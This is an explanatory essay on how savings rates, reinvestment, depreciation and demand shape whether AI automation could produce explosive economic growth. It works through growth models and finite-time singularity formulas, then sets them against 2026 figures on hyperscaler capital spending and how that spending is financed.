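# Saving, reinvestment and consumer demand as conditions for an AI-driven growth explosion

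## Growth explosions and the part played by saving

An AI-driven growth explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines take over production and research, and world output then grows many times faster than it does today. The recent debate among economists began with Nordhaus (2015), whose tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* suggested that no such explosion was near. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked out conditions under which automation could raise growth rates without limit. Davidson (2021) reviewed the theory in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* and judged an explosion this century plausible but far from certain. Opinions still differ widely, as Potlogea and Ho (2025) showed in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years,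 while others think world growth above 30% a year is plausible.

Davidson defined explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate, and this is the usual threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a crash does not count. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three and is almost fourteen times its original size after a decade.

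### Capital and the accumulation rule

Output (Y) is what an economy produces in a year. People consume part of it, and the rest goes into capital (K), meaning all produced equipment: factories and trucks, but also computer chips, data centres and robots. The savings rate (s) is the share of output that goes to investment instead of consumption. "Investment" in this sense means new capital goods, as OpenStax's *Measuring the Size of the Economy* explains, and has nothing to do with buying shares or bonds. Capital also wears out, and the depreciation rate (δ) is the fraction that disappears each year. Together these give the accumulation rule:

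change in K = sY − δK

Statisticians track real capital in the same way. In a worked example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis handbook *Estimating Methods* (2023), a stock of equipment starts the year at $110, gains $20 from investment, loses $11 to depreciation and ends at $119.

The rule is at the centre of the Solow model, the standard first model of economic growth. Sims (2026), in *Capital Accumulation and the Steady State in the Solow Model*, presents the model to undergraduates as four equations. Capital and labour produce output; output is divided into consumption and investment; next year's capital is this year's investment plus the capital left after depreciation; and investment is a fixed fraction of output. Even this standard model therefore contains a feedback loop, in which more capital produces more output and more output leads to more investment in capital.

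With a fixed workforce, the reinvestment loop slows and eventually stops. Davidson explains that if a firm keeps adding machines, its workers eventually have no time to run more of them, so another machine adds very little output. Depreciation, however, keeps rising in proportion to the capital stock. Whelan (2021) shows in *Advanced Macroeconomics Notes* that capital stops growing when saving equals depreciation (sY = δK), at which point the ratio of capital to output is s/δ.

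Suppose people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then settles at four times annual output. If people double their saving to 40%, it settles at eight times annual output. Under a common assumption about production, in which capital earns a third of all income, the extra saving eventually raises output by about 41% and consumption by only 6%, and then growth stops again. Saving affects how rich this economy becomes but not how fast it grows in the long run. Long-run growth requires technology that keeps making each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts that improvement at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Capital then grows along with output, and growth per person settles to a steady rate.

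### When machines can do the workers' tasks

All of this depends on labour being the one input that does not increase with output. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable in every growth model. Labour probably was too for most of history, since more food allowed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. From about 1880, however, families in the richest countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people. Davidson concedes that the ancient data are very uncertain and that many economists instead see a single increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution.

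Machines that could do the workers' tasks would restore the link, because a firm can order another machine and cannot order another person. In the simplest case machines do everything, and output is just Y = AK, where A is the productivity of capital. Trammell and Korinek give A a concrete reading: it is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Putting this into the accumulation rule gives

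change in K = sAK − δK, so that capital grows at the rate sA − δ.

No term in this expression shrinks as K grows. If each machine can build two more a year, people save 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, then machines and output both grow by 35% a year, which counts as explosive by the convention. If people save 10%, growth is 15%. The savings rate, which affected only the level of output in the Solow model, now determines how fast output grows.

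If A is also rising, growth speeds up from year to year. Research raises A, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two feedback loops in this process. In the technological feedback loop, better technology makes further research more productive without any extra spending. For example, an AI system that finds a way to train AI systems with less compute lets a laboratory run more research on the same chips. In the economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more capital and more research, which raise output again. In the paper's model, growth accelerates if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. The technological loop could in principle run for some time on a constant budget, but the economic loop requires continued reinvestment.

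### Exponential, superexponential and finite-time growth

"Explosive" is used loosely in this literature. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use it for growth that accelerates, whatever its current rate, while the 30% convention depends only on the rate. An economy growing at a constant 35% a year meets the convention but not their definition, because its growth is exponential rather than accelerating.

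Growth is exponential when its percentage rate is constant and superexponential when that rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues call superexponential growth a Type I explosion if output stays finite at every date. Their example is an economy with Y = AK and steadily improving A. In what they call a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a definite date (a finite-time singularity). This can happen once machines do all of the research as well. The table compares three invented economies that start with the same output and growth rate. In the middle column the growth rate doubles every ten years, and in the last column it rises in proportion to output.

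| Year | Exponential | Superexponential, always finite | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 5 | 165 (10%) | 182 (14%) | 200 (20%) |
| 9 | 246 (10%) | 349 (19%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| 10 | 272 (10%) | 423 (20%) | infinite |
| 20 | 739 (10%) | 7,580 (40%) | – |

*Output, with the continuously compounded annual growth rate at that moment in brackets.*

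Economists often write the growth of a quantity as proportional to that quantity raised to some power r. Any r above 1 then produces a singularity, where the quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this is partly an artefact of the formula, since other equally simple formulas give growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord also points out that a singularity requires the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes to shrink rapidly towards zero. This seems a demanding condition for an economy that has to build factories and power lines.

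Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts how von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population in 1960, and projected an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. In Ord's view, such a model must stop fitting at some point before the singularity, because a limit it left out takes over. The curve may still describe a long stretch of very fast growth before then.

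### Substitutes and complements

Full automation is an extreme case. With anything less, the results depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily one good or input replaces another. For example, if margarine becomes 1% cheaper relative to butter and shoppers respond by buying 3% more margarine relative to butter, the elasticity is 3. Spending on margarine rises relative to spending on butter, because the extra quantity more than offsets the lower price. Goods with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes in this sense.

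Cars and petrol are complements, which means their elasticity of substitution is below 1. If cars become 1% cheaper and drivers buy only 0.5% more of them relative to fuel, the elasticity is 0.5, and drivers spend a smaller share of their motoring budget on cars. When one complement becomes abundant, a larger share of spending goes to the other.

The elasticity of substitution also describes how easily machines can replace workers. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour are currently complements, or at most on the borderline, so accumulating capital does not drive growth by itself. They reserve the term "transformative AI" for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that accumulating it does drive growth. Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to tasks. If tasks are complements, the least productive ones limit output, and in their model growth does not explode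 while people still have to do some fixed fraction of the work. At an elasticity of exactly 1, automating a large enough fraction can be enough to make growth explode.

### What real GDP counts

The number of machines can grow explosively without GDP doing the same, because of how statisticians combine different goods. Real GDP growth is very nearly the average growth in the quantities of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a good that takes 20% of consumer spending. If its quantity rises by 1%, real consumption rises by 0.2%. Similarly, if robot production doubles in a year when robots account for 5% of spending, it adds about five percentage points to GDP growth.

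The official US method uses prices from two adjacent years. BEA's handbook gives the example of an economy that produces only apples and oranges, in which the number of apples doubles while the number of oranges falls by a third. Total fruit output rises by 20% at the first year's prices and by about 6% at the second year's. BEA takes the geometric average of the two growth factors, which gives growth of 12.7%, and chains these results together from year to year.

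The choice of prices can greatly affect measured growth when one good becomes cheap very quickly. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the US economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices but by 37.4% at 1970 prices. The 1970 figure is so high because categories whose relative prices had since fallen, above all computers, were weighted by their high 1970 prices. It would count as explosive growth, but nobody noticed such growth at the time, and the modern method, chain aggregation, rightly does not record it.

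BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines GDP as the sum of personal consumption, private investment, net exports and government spending. A new data centre therefore counts as investment and adds to GDP in the year it is built, even if it never produces anything households want. As a result, the number of machines, the amount people consume and measured GDP can diverge. Trammell adds that none of these is the same as prosperity, and that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in either GDP or prosperity without the other.

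### Who pays and who buys

An explosion in output depends on people's choices about saving and spending, as well as on whether machines are technically able to do research. Somebody has to give up consumption to pay for the next round of machines, and somebody has to want what the machines make, or at least expect that others will.

People who expect to be far richer in a few years may see little reason to save now. The return on saving would also be higher, and Trammell and Korinek note that the savings rate could rise or fall as interest rates rise. If automation removes most wages, many households lose the income from which they both save and buy, and the outcome depends on how the owners of capital use their income. People with plenty of money may also reach satiation, the point at which more of a good, or of all goods, is worth almost nothing to them.

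People may keep wanting things that only other people can provide. Erdil and Besiroglu include a preference for human-made goods among the nine objections they examine, though they doubt it would survive once AI could flexibly replace human labour. If the preference did survive, spending would shift towards nurses, teachers and performers as manufactured goods became cheap, a version of the Baumol effect. Measured growth could then stay modest even as the number of machines multiplied.

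## How much output must be reinvested

If people save a constant share of output, however rich they become, the savings rate could determine whether growth explodes or only how soon it does.

In the simplest automated economy, with Y = AK, growth is sA − δ and never accelerates. Output in today's economies is roughly a third of the capital stock. Erdil and Besiroglu put US output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and capital at about $70 trillion. If A stayed at one third after full automation and 5% of capital wore out each year, an economy that saved 24% of its output would grow by 3% a year. An economy that saved everything would grow by 28%, still short of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that are more productive than today's capital, or that become so over time.

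### Productivity that rises with capital

Productivity (A) may rise as capital (K) accumulates, because some of the machines are used for research. A simple model of this is A = BK^ε, where B is a constant and ε is the percentage by which productivity rises when capital grows by 1%. A value of about 0.3 for ε seems reasonable. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that 1% more research effort in the US eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. If machines did all the research, and a constant fraction of machines were used for it, ε would be close to that number.

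Without depreciation, the accumulation rule becomes

change in K = sBK^(1+ε), so that capital grows at the rate sBK^ε.

The growth rate now rises with K. Dividing both sides by K^(1+ε) and integrating over time gives

K^(−ε) = K₀^(−ε) − εsBt,

where K₀ is the starting capital and t is the number of years. The right-hand side falls in a straight line, and capital becomes infinite when it reaches zero. Since capital initially grows at the rate g₀ = sBK₀^ε, the blow-up time is

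t* = 1/(εg₀).

With Y/K at one third and a savings rate of 24%, capital initially grows by 8% a year. If ε is 0.3, the singularity arrives after 1/(0.3 × 0.08), or about 42 years. If people save 12%, capital initially grows by 4% a year and the wait is about 83 years. The wait in this model is inversely proportional to the savings rate, so a lower rate delays the explosion but never prevents it.

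The formula also applies at every later date, with the current growth rate in place of the initial one. In this example, output grows 1.3 times as fast as capital. Output growth passes 30% a year after about 27 years at a savings rate of 24%, and after about 69 years at 12%. Both economies then have about 14 years left. Saving more shortens the slow early phase but not the time left once growth has reached a given rate.

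Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same behaviour for an economy with any number of inputs. They assume that investment can increase every input, that the inputs grow in fixed proportions, and that doubling all of them more than doubles output. Output then reaches infinity in finite time at any constant positive savings rate s, because s only multiplies the speed of the process.

The initial growth rate accounts for most of the difference between long and short forecasts. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* applies the formula to AI software, with ε at 0.39 and software quality initially doubling about every four and a half months, and gets a blow-up time of under 17 months. That ε is not much larger than the 0.3 used above, but software initially improves by about 15% a month, while capital in the earlier example grows by 8% a year.

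### Depreciation and a falling savings rate

Depreciation changes the first answer, because an economy must save enough to replace worn-out machines before it can add any. Capital now grows at the rate sA − δ, so if A starts at one third and δ is 5%, growth is positive only if s is above 15%. If s is lower, capital shrinks and productivity falls with it, which makes capital shrink faster. If s is higher, growth accelerates as before but from a lower starting rate, and the blow-up time becomes (1/εδ) × ln[sA₀/(sA₀ − δ)], where A₀ is the starting productivity.

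| Savings rate | Years to singularity, no depreciation | Years to singularity, 5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 83 | never |
| 16% | 63 | 185 |
| 20% | 50 | 92 |
| 24% | 42 | 65 |
| 30% | 33 | 46 |
| 40% | 25 | 31 |

*Based on Y/K = 1/3 at the start and ε = 0.3.*

The 15% figure is δ divided by A, so it changes with both and is not a property of real economies. If machines were three times as productive, 5% would be enough. If they wore out as fast as computer chips, at perhaps 30% a year, people would have to save more than 90% of output at today's productivity. Research that raised A from outside this loop would also lower the threshold over time, so an economy that started below it could eventually end up above it.

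Saving might also decline as the economy grows. Let the savings rate be s = s₀(K/K₀)^(−φ), so that it falls by φ% whenever capital grows by 1%. If we again ignore depreciation, the growth rate of capital is proportional to K^(ε−φ). The singularity occurs only if φ is below ε, in which case the blow-up time is 1/[(ε − φ)g₀].

With an initial savings rate of 24% and ε at 0.3, a φ of 0.1 delays the singularity from 42 years to 63, and the savings rate falls to 12% by the time capital has grown a thousandfold. A φ of 0.2 delays it to 125 years, and the savings rate falls to 6% at the same level of capital. At a φ of 0.3, the decline in saving exactly cancels the rise in productivity, and capital grows by a steady 8% a year. Above 0.3, growth slows. The savings rate can therefore fall towards zero without preventing an explosion, provided that productivity rises faster than saving falls.

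*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses a stricter requirement. It proves that, in its model of automation driven by data, output explodes in finite time if the savings rate eventually stays above some positive minimum, which can be small. The calculation with φ suggests that such a minimum is sufficient but may not be necessary.

### The price of an AI worker

An explosion that arrives in 65 or 90 years is perhaps not what most people have in mind. A different question is how much saving would produce 30% growth directly, without waiting for productivity to rise. Erdil and Besiroglu answered it in 2023, in a calculation they revised in 2024. Their economy combines workers and capital, with workers accounting for 70% of output. Technology stays constant, but people can now invest in AI workers as well as in ordinary capital. The growth rate, before depreciation, is roughly

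1,262 × s / c^0.7,

where c is the cost in dollars of the equipment that does one human worker's job. Growth passes 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

The exponent of 0.7 reflects the workers' share of output. Because workers are not the only input, a 1% cut in their cost raises growth by only 0.7%. If people save half as much, AI workers must become about 2.7 times cheaper to keep growth the same.

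Erdil and Besiroglu based c on the human brain, which they assumed in their central case takes 10^15 calculations a second to match. They priced this using Nvidia's H100, then the leading data-centre chip, at $30,000 for the chip and another $30,000 for three years of electricity. This gave about $15,000 per worker and a required savings rate of about 20%, which they describe as in line with historical rates in Western countries. If the brain estimate is ten times higher, the cost rises to $150,000 per worker and people would have to invest all output. These figures ignore depreciation. If equipment wears out at 30% a year, the required rate at $15,000 per worker doubles to about 40%, a level that some East Asian countries have reached.

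| Cost of an AI worker | Savings rate for 30% growth, no depreciation | With 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 100% | impossible |
| $65,000 | 56% | impossible |
| $15,000 | 20% | 40% |
| $6,500 | 11% | 22% |
| $1,500 | 4% | 8% |

The $15,000 is a yearly running cost, which spreads the chip and its electricity over three years, whereas the growth equation requires the purchase price of the equipment. At the same H100 price, hardware equivalent to one brain costs about $19,000, which raises the required savings rate from 20% to 23%. This correction matters much less than the uncertainty about how much hardware is equivalent to one brain.

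The prices are also out of date. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. If that trend held from 2023 to late 2026, the $15,000 worker would now cost around $6,500 and the $150,000 worker around $65,000, and the required savings rates would fall to 11% and 56%. Actual prices may be higher, since this calculation leaves out the effect of heavy demand on chip prices.

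Software improvements have been reducing the cost of running AI faster than hardware improvements have. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The estimate is based on the prices of openly available models and excludes the effect of better hardware. Tadepalli combines it with three estimates from the training of models and arrives at a factor of about 2.5. Suppose an AI system is barely able to do a certain job, at a cost of $150,000 per worker. If its running costs then fell 2.5-fold a year, the cost after two years would be $24,000, and the required savings rate would fall from 100% to 28%. The price in any particular year therefore matters less than it appears to, assuming that progress on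 test questions carries over to whole jobs.

Robots are a more serious omission. Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out of c, though they mention that an industrial robot for a task such as spot welding cost on the order of $100,000. If half of all AI workers needed a $100,000 robot and the computing for each worker cost $6,500, the average worker would cost $56,500. People would then have to invest about 50% of output to reach 30% growth, even if nothing wore out. The true figure could be much lower, because a robot that worked day and night might replace several people and mass production might make robots far cheaper. Still, the required savings rate seems to depend at least as much on the price of robots as on the price of chips.

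### Delays in building

All these calculations assume that spending turns into working equipment at once. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a lag between saving and investment. If the lag is as long as 1/(sA), growth falls to about 62% of what it would otherwise be. They conclude that this effect is small compared with the other uncertainties and can be ignored.

That seems right for an economy well above the threshold, but not for one that only just meets it. An economy that would grow by 30% without delays grows by about 19% with a lag of three years and four months. It must double its saving to get back to 30%. The delay also multiplies the effect of depreciation. For a $15,000 worker, the required savings rate rises from 20% to 40% with the lag alone, and to 80% with both the lag and 30% depreciation. For a $6,500 worker, the rate with both is about 45%.

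A true singularity needs ever shorter cycles, so a delay that never shrinks rules one out. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, as it is in the fixed-delay model of *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Ord considers a cycle time that shrinks for a while and then reaches a minimum. If each cycle improves the technology by the same percentage, growth accelerates at first and then settles at a very fast but constant rate. Construction times would also push back the blow-up dates calculated above.

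### The explosion condition

So far the economy has contained one general kind of technology. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues allow for several research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In a simplified version, with separate research on software, hardware and everything else, the technological and economic feedback loops make growth accelerate if

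f_S r_S + f_H r_H + 1.5 f_A r_A + f_Y > 1

The f terms are the shares of human tasks that machines have taken over in software research (f_S), hardware research (f_H), other research (f_A) and the production of goods and services (f_Y). Each r is the return to research effort, or the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. A low r means ideas quickly get harder to find.

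Suppose effective compute (the number of chips multiplied by the quality of the hardware and software) rises by 1%. The extra compute does more research and production, which in turn lead to more compute. Each term gives the further percentage increase in compute through one route. If the total is above 1, each round of increases is larger than the last, and growth accelerates.

| Term | How extra compute leads to more compute | Size at full automation |
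|---|---|---|
| f_S r_S | more software research, better software | 1 |
| f_H r_H | more hardware research, better chips | 5 |
| 1.5 f_A r_A | more research elsewhere, higher output, more chips | 0.48 |
| f_Y | more production, higher output, more chips | 1 |

The first two terms belong to the technological loop. The other two are economic, because they work only if someone spends part of the extra output on more chips. The factor of 1.5 appears because higher output also pays for more ordinary capital, which raises output again. This effect is already included in f_Y. The value of 1.5 is based on the assumption that capital earns a third of income.

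The returns in the table are round numbers close to published estimates. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts r at around 1 for software, or possibly slightly higher, and reports a recent value of about 5 for hardware. For the rest of the economy, r is 0.32, as mentioned earlier.

The thresholds that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give follow from these values. Automating 20% of hardware research is enough by itself, since 5 × 20% is 1. The threshold falls to 17% if machines do the same share of software and hardware research, and to 13% if they do the same share of every activity. These low thresholds depend heavily on the return to hardware research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect that return to fall as the easy gains run out, and experts they cite think that current chip technology is approaching fundamental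 limits. If r for hardware were 2, the three thresholds would rise to 50%, 33% and 22%. The simplified condition also assumes that automated tasks can make up for human ones fairly easily, although Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

The condition for accelerating growth does not include the savings rate. If people invest a constant share of output, investment grows at the same percentage rate as output, whatever that share is. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill illustrate this with a system in which 200 units of input produce 20 units of output. Reinvesting 10% of the output adds 2 units, so inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing by 1% takes 4 new units, which requires 40 units of output at the same reinvestment rate. Growth accelerates if output has more than doubled and slows if it has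 less than doubled. If people reinvested 20% instead, growth would start at 2%, but the test for acceleration would be the same.

The level of a constant savings rate affects the speed of the loops but not their strength. The condition applies only if investment covers depreciation and people do not reduce the share they save too quickly as they get richer. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues rely on Trammell and Korinek for the view that savers would not cut back enough to prevent an explosion. A falling savings rate would weaken only the economic terms, because the number of chips would then grow more slowly than output. The thresholds of 17% and 20% involve no economic terms, so they would still hold if spending only kept the number of chips constant.

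Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified condition, full automation of software research contributes exactly 1, the threshold above which growth accelerates. Automating 5% of the work in other sectors adds 0.32, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research. If the return to software research were only 0.5, the total would be 0.82 and growth would not accelerate.

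Six years is much shorter than the 42 or 65 years calculated earlier. By the one-loop formula, with ε at 0.3, a singularity in six years requires an initial growth rate of about 56% a year. No large economy has grown that fast, but the efficiency of AI software has improved even faster. The six-year horizon therefore depends on whether the AI sector can speed up growth in the rest of the economy, and the amount of new spending affects whether it can.

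### Software research on existing chips

A developer can use better software on its existing chips almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this point in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, the chips one leading developer already owns could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If the returns to software research stayed at the historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

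Tadepalli examines this case with the numbers of chips and human researchers held constant. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given chip produces on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still perform limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of automated work. Efficiency gains therefore enlarge the automated workforce, as buying chips does in the economic loop.

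For growth to accelerate, the returns on both margins, capability and efficiency, must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both have wide ranges that include values below 1. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion, but it indicates that the question is close. Efficiency was the weaker margin in 80% of the simulations.

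Research may not be able to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, because researchers also use chips to run experiments. If experiments and thinking are complements, millions of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) identifies easy substitution between computing power and cognitive work as a necessary condition for a software-only explosion. Evidence on whether this condition holds is mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The constraint would be much weaker if small experiments turn out to be a good enough guide to large systems. Tadepalli's model does not include computing for experiments or training, so its results cannot settle the question.

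The historical data also come from years when budgets were growing rapidly, so using them to estimate what software research could do without new spending is an extrapolation. In Tadepalli's calibration, staff at leading AI laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and better software accounts for only 46% of the recent growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, with more computing power accounting for the rest.

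The chip loops are more likely than the software loop to accelerate, but they also cost more. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish research on chip technology from chip production, in which AI systems and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. They put the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, if people did nothing to slow it, at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. They are most confident about production because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Production is also the most expensive loop, since every doubling requires a second set of machines and buildings. The cost of improving chip technology falls between the other two. The design work needs little besides computing, but a better design adds nothing to effective compute until someone manufactures the chip and a developer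 buys it.

For general output, the savings threshold gives a rough idea of how much software improvements could help. They reduce the number of chips that each AI worker needs, and so reduce c. In the earlier example with robots, however, even free computing would lower the required savings rate only from about 50% to about 46%.

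## How much is being reinvested in AI in 2026

Goldman Sachs forecasts in *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) that the world will spend about $1 trillion, or 0.9% of its GDP, on equipment and buildings for AI this year. About $581 billion of that is in the United States, or 1.8% of US GDP. These shares are far below the roughly 20% that Erdil and Besiroglu's central case requires for 30% growth, but they are rising fast. Goldman Sachs estimates that more than half of all AI investment since 2022 will have taken place in 2026.

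### Spending as a share of output

Five American hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, spend most of the money. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles these companies' capital spending from company filings and forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Share of US GDP | Rough share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
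| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% | 1.0% |

*Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The last column assumes world output of $110 trillion throughout.*

The US shares are approximate, because they divide worldwide spending by US output and include spending on things like Amazon's warehouses. Goldman Sachs economists tried to correct for this by subtracting what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, adding spending by private and foreign companies, and using the locations of announced projects to estimate how much of the investment is in the US. These corrections raise the usual worldwide figure by about $200 billion and lower the US figure by about the same amount.

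Published totals also differ because companies define capital spending differently. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts 2025 spending at nearly $500 billion, compared with $381 billion in the table, partly because it includes new finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Official US statistics give a lower figure. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) estimates that AI-related construction, computers and networking equipment accounted for about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Spending has climbed since then, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

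These figures exclude researchers' salaries, so the full AI reinvestment share is somewhat higher, perhaps 2% for the US in 2026.

### Earlier investment booms

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that US data centres will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year on average. That share is large for a single technology but not unprecedented. An earlier draft of the paper gives the averages for four previous booms.

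| US investment boom | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% |

Peaks were higher than these averages. Goldman Sachs puts the peak for earlier general-purpose technologies at between 2% and 5% of GDP. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) gives 1.2% for telecommunications in 2000 and 6.6% for housing in 2005. Some East Asian economies have saved around 40% of their output, so a society can invest much more than 3%. However, that money paid for homes, roads and factories of every kind, so no single industry had to absorb it all.

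AI equipment also wears out sooner than railways or houses. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The same amount of investment therefore leaves less lasting equipment, and a larger share of each year's spending soon goes to replacements.

### Growth in computing capacity

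The world's AI computing capacity is growing much faster than the money spent on it. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The lower figure is the better guide to future growth, because total capacity cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes both estimates, recorded roughly sixfold growth in these additions in 2023.

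More spending seems to account for most of the increase. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as in the trend Erdil and Besiroglu cite, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Spending must then grow about 1.9-fold to explain the rest, close to the near-doubling in the table. Developers are also getting more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

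### Who pays for the data centres

The economic feedback loop closes only if AI's output pays for the next round of AI investment. The money currently comes from AI customers, from the profits of older businesses, and from lenders and shareholders.

Sales to AI customers are growing quickly but do not yet cover the investment. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reports third-quarter revenue of $46 billion at Amazon's cloud business (up 39% from a year earlier), $33 billion at Microsoft's (up 48%) and $31 billion at Google's (up 103%). This revenue totalled about $110 billion, while capital spending in the same quarter was about $148 billion at Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Alphabet combined. Cloud revenue would therefore not have covered capital spending even if all of it had come from AI and the data centres had cost nothing to run.

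Profits from advertising, retail and office software have covered much of the difference. The companies earn this money themselves, but largely from outside the AI loop. The boundary is hard to draw at Meta because it uses AI mainly to make its advertising more effective.

These profits are no longer enough to cover capital spending either. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Fitzgerald reports that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over a year. In the third quarter it was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft. One quarter may not be representative, and Alphabet's result included a $5.2 billion European fine. Even so, free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta earlier than Epoch AI had expected.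 Its extrapolation of trends up to the first quarter had them reaching this point only in 2027.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Fortune (2026) took these figures from the company's November securities filing for *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing that quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its revenue therefore covered almost all of its running costs, including computing. But Anthropic also disclosed in the filing about $895 billion of future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors provide the money.

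OpenAI's computing bills have been growing about threefold a year, and Anthropic's fourfold. When an AI developer pays these bills with its investors' money, the cloud company records the payment as revenue. Some of what looks like income from AI is therefore outside investment passed on by developers.

### What outside finance can and cannot do

Hyperscalers are now raising money by selling bonds and shares. Morgan Stanley expects their capital spending to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027, while their operations bring in about $1 trillion, according to 董's *AI“资本局*. They account for 19% of bonds issued this year by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from 2% in 2025. Alphabet has stopped buying back its own shares, which used to cost it over $60 billion a year, and has sold $50 billion of new ones. Hyperscalers and the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom have also made $3.1 trillion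 of commitments and guarantees that do not yet appear as debts on their balance sheets.

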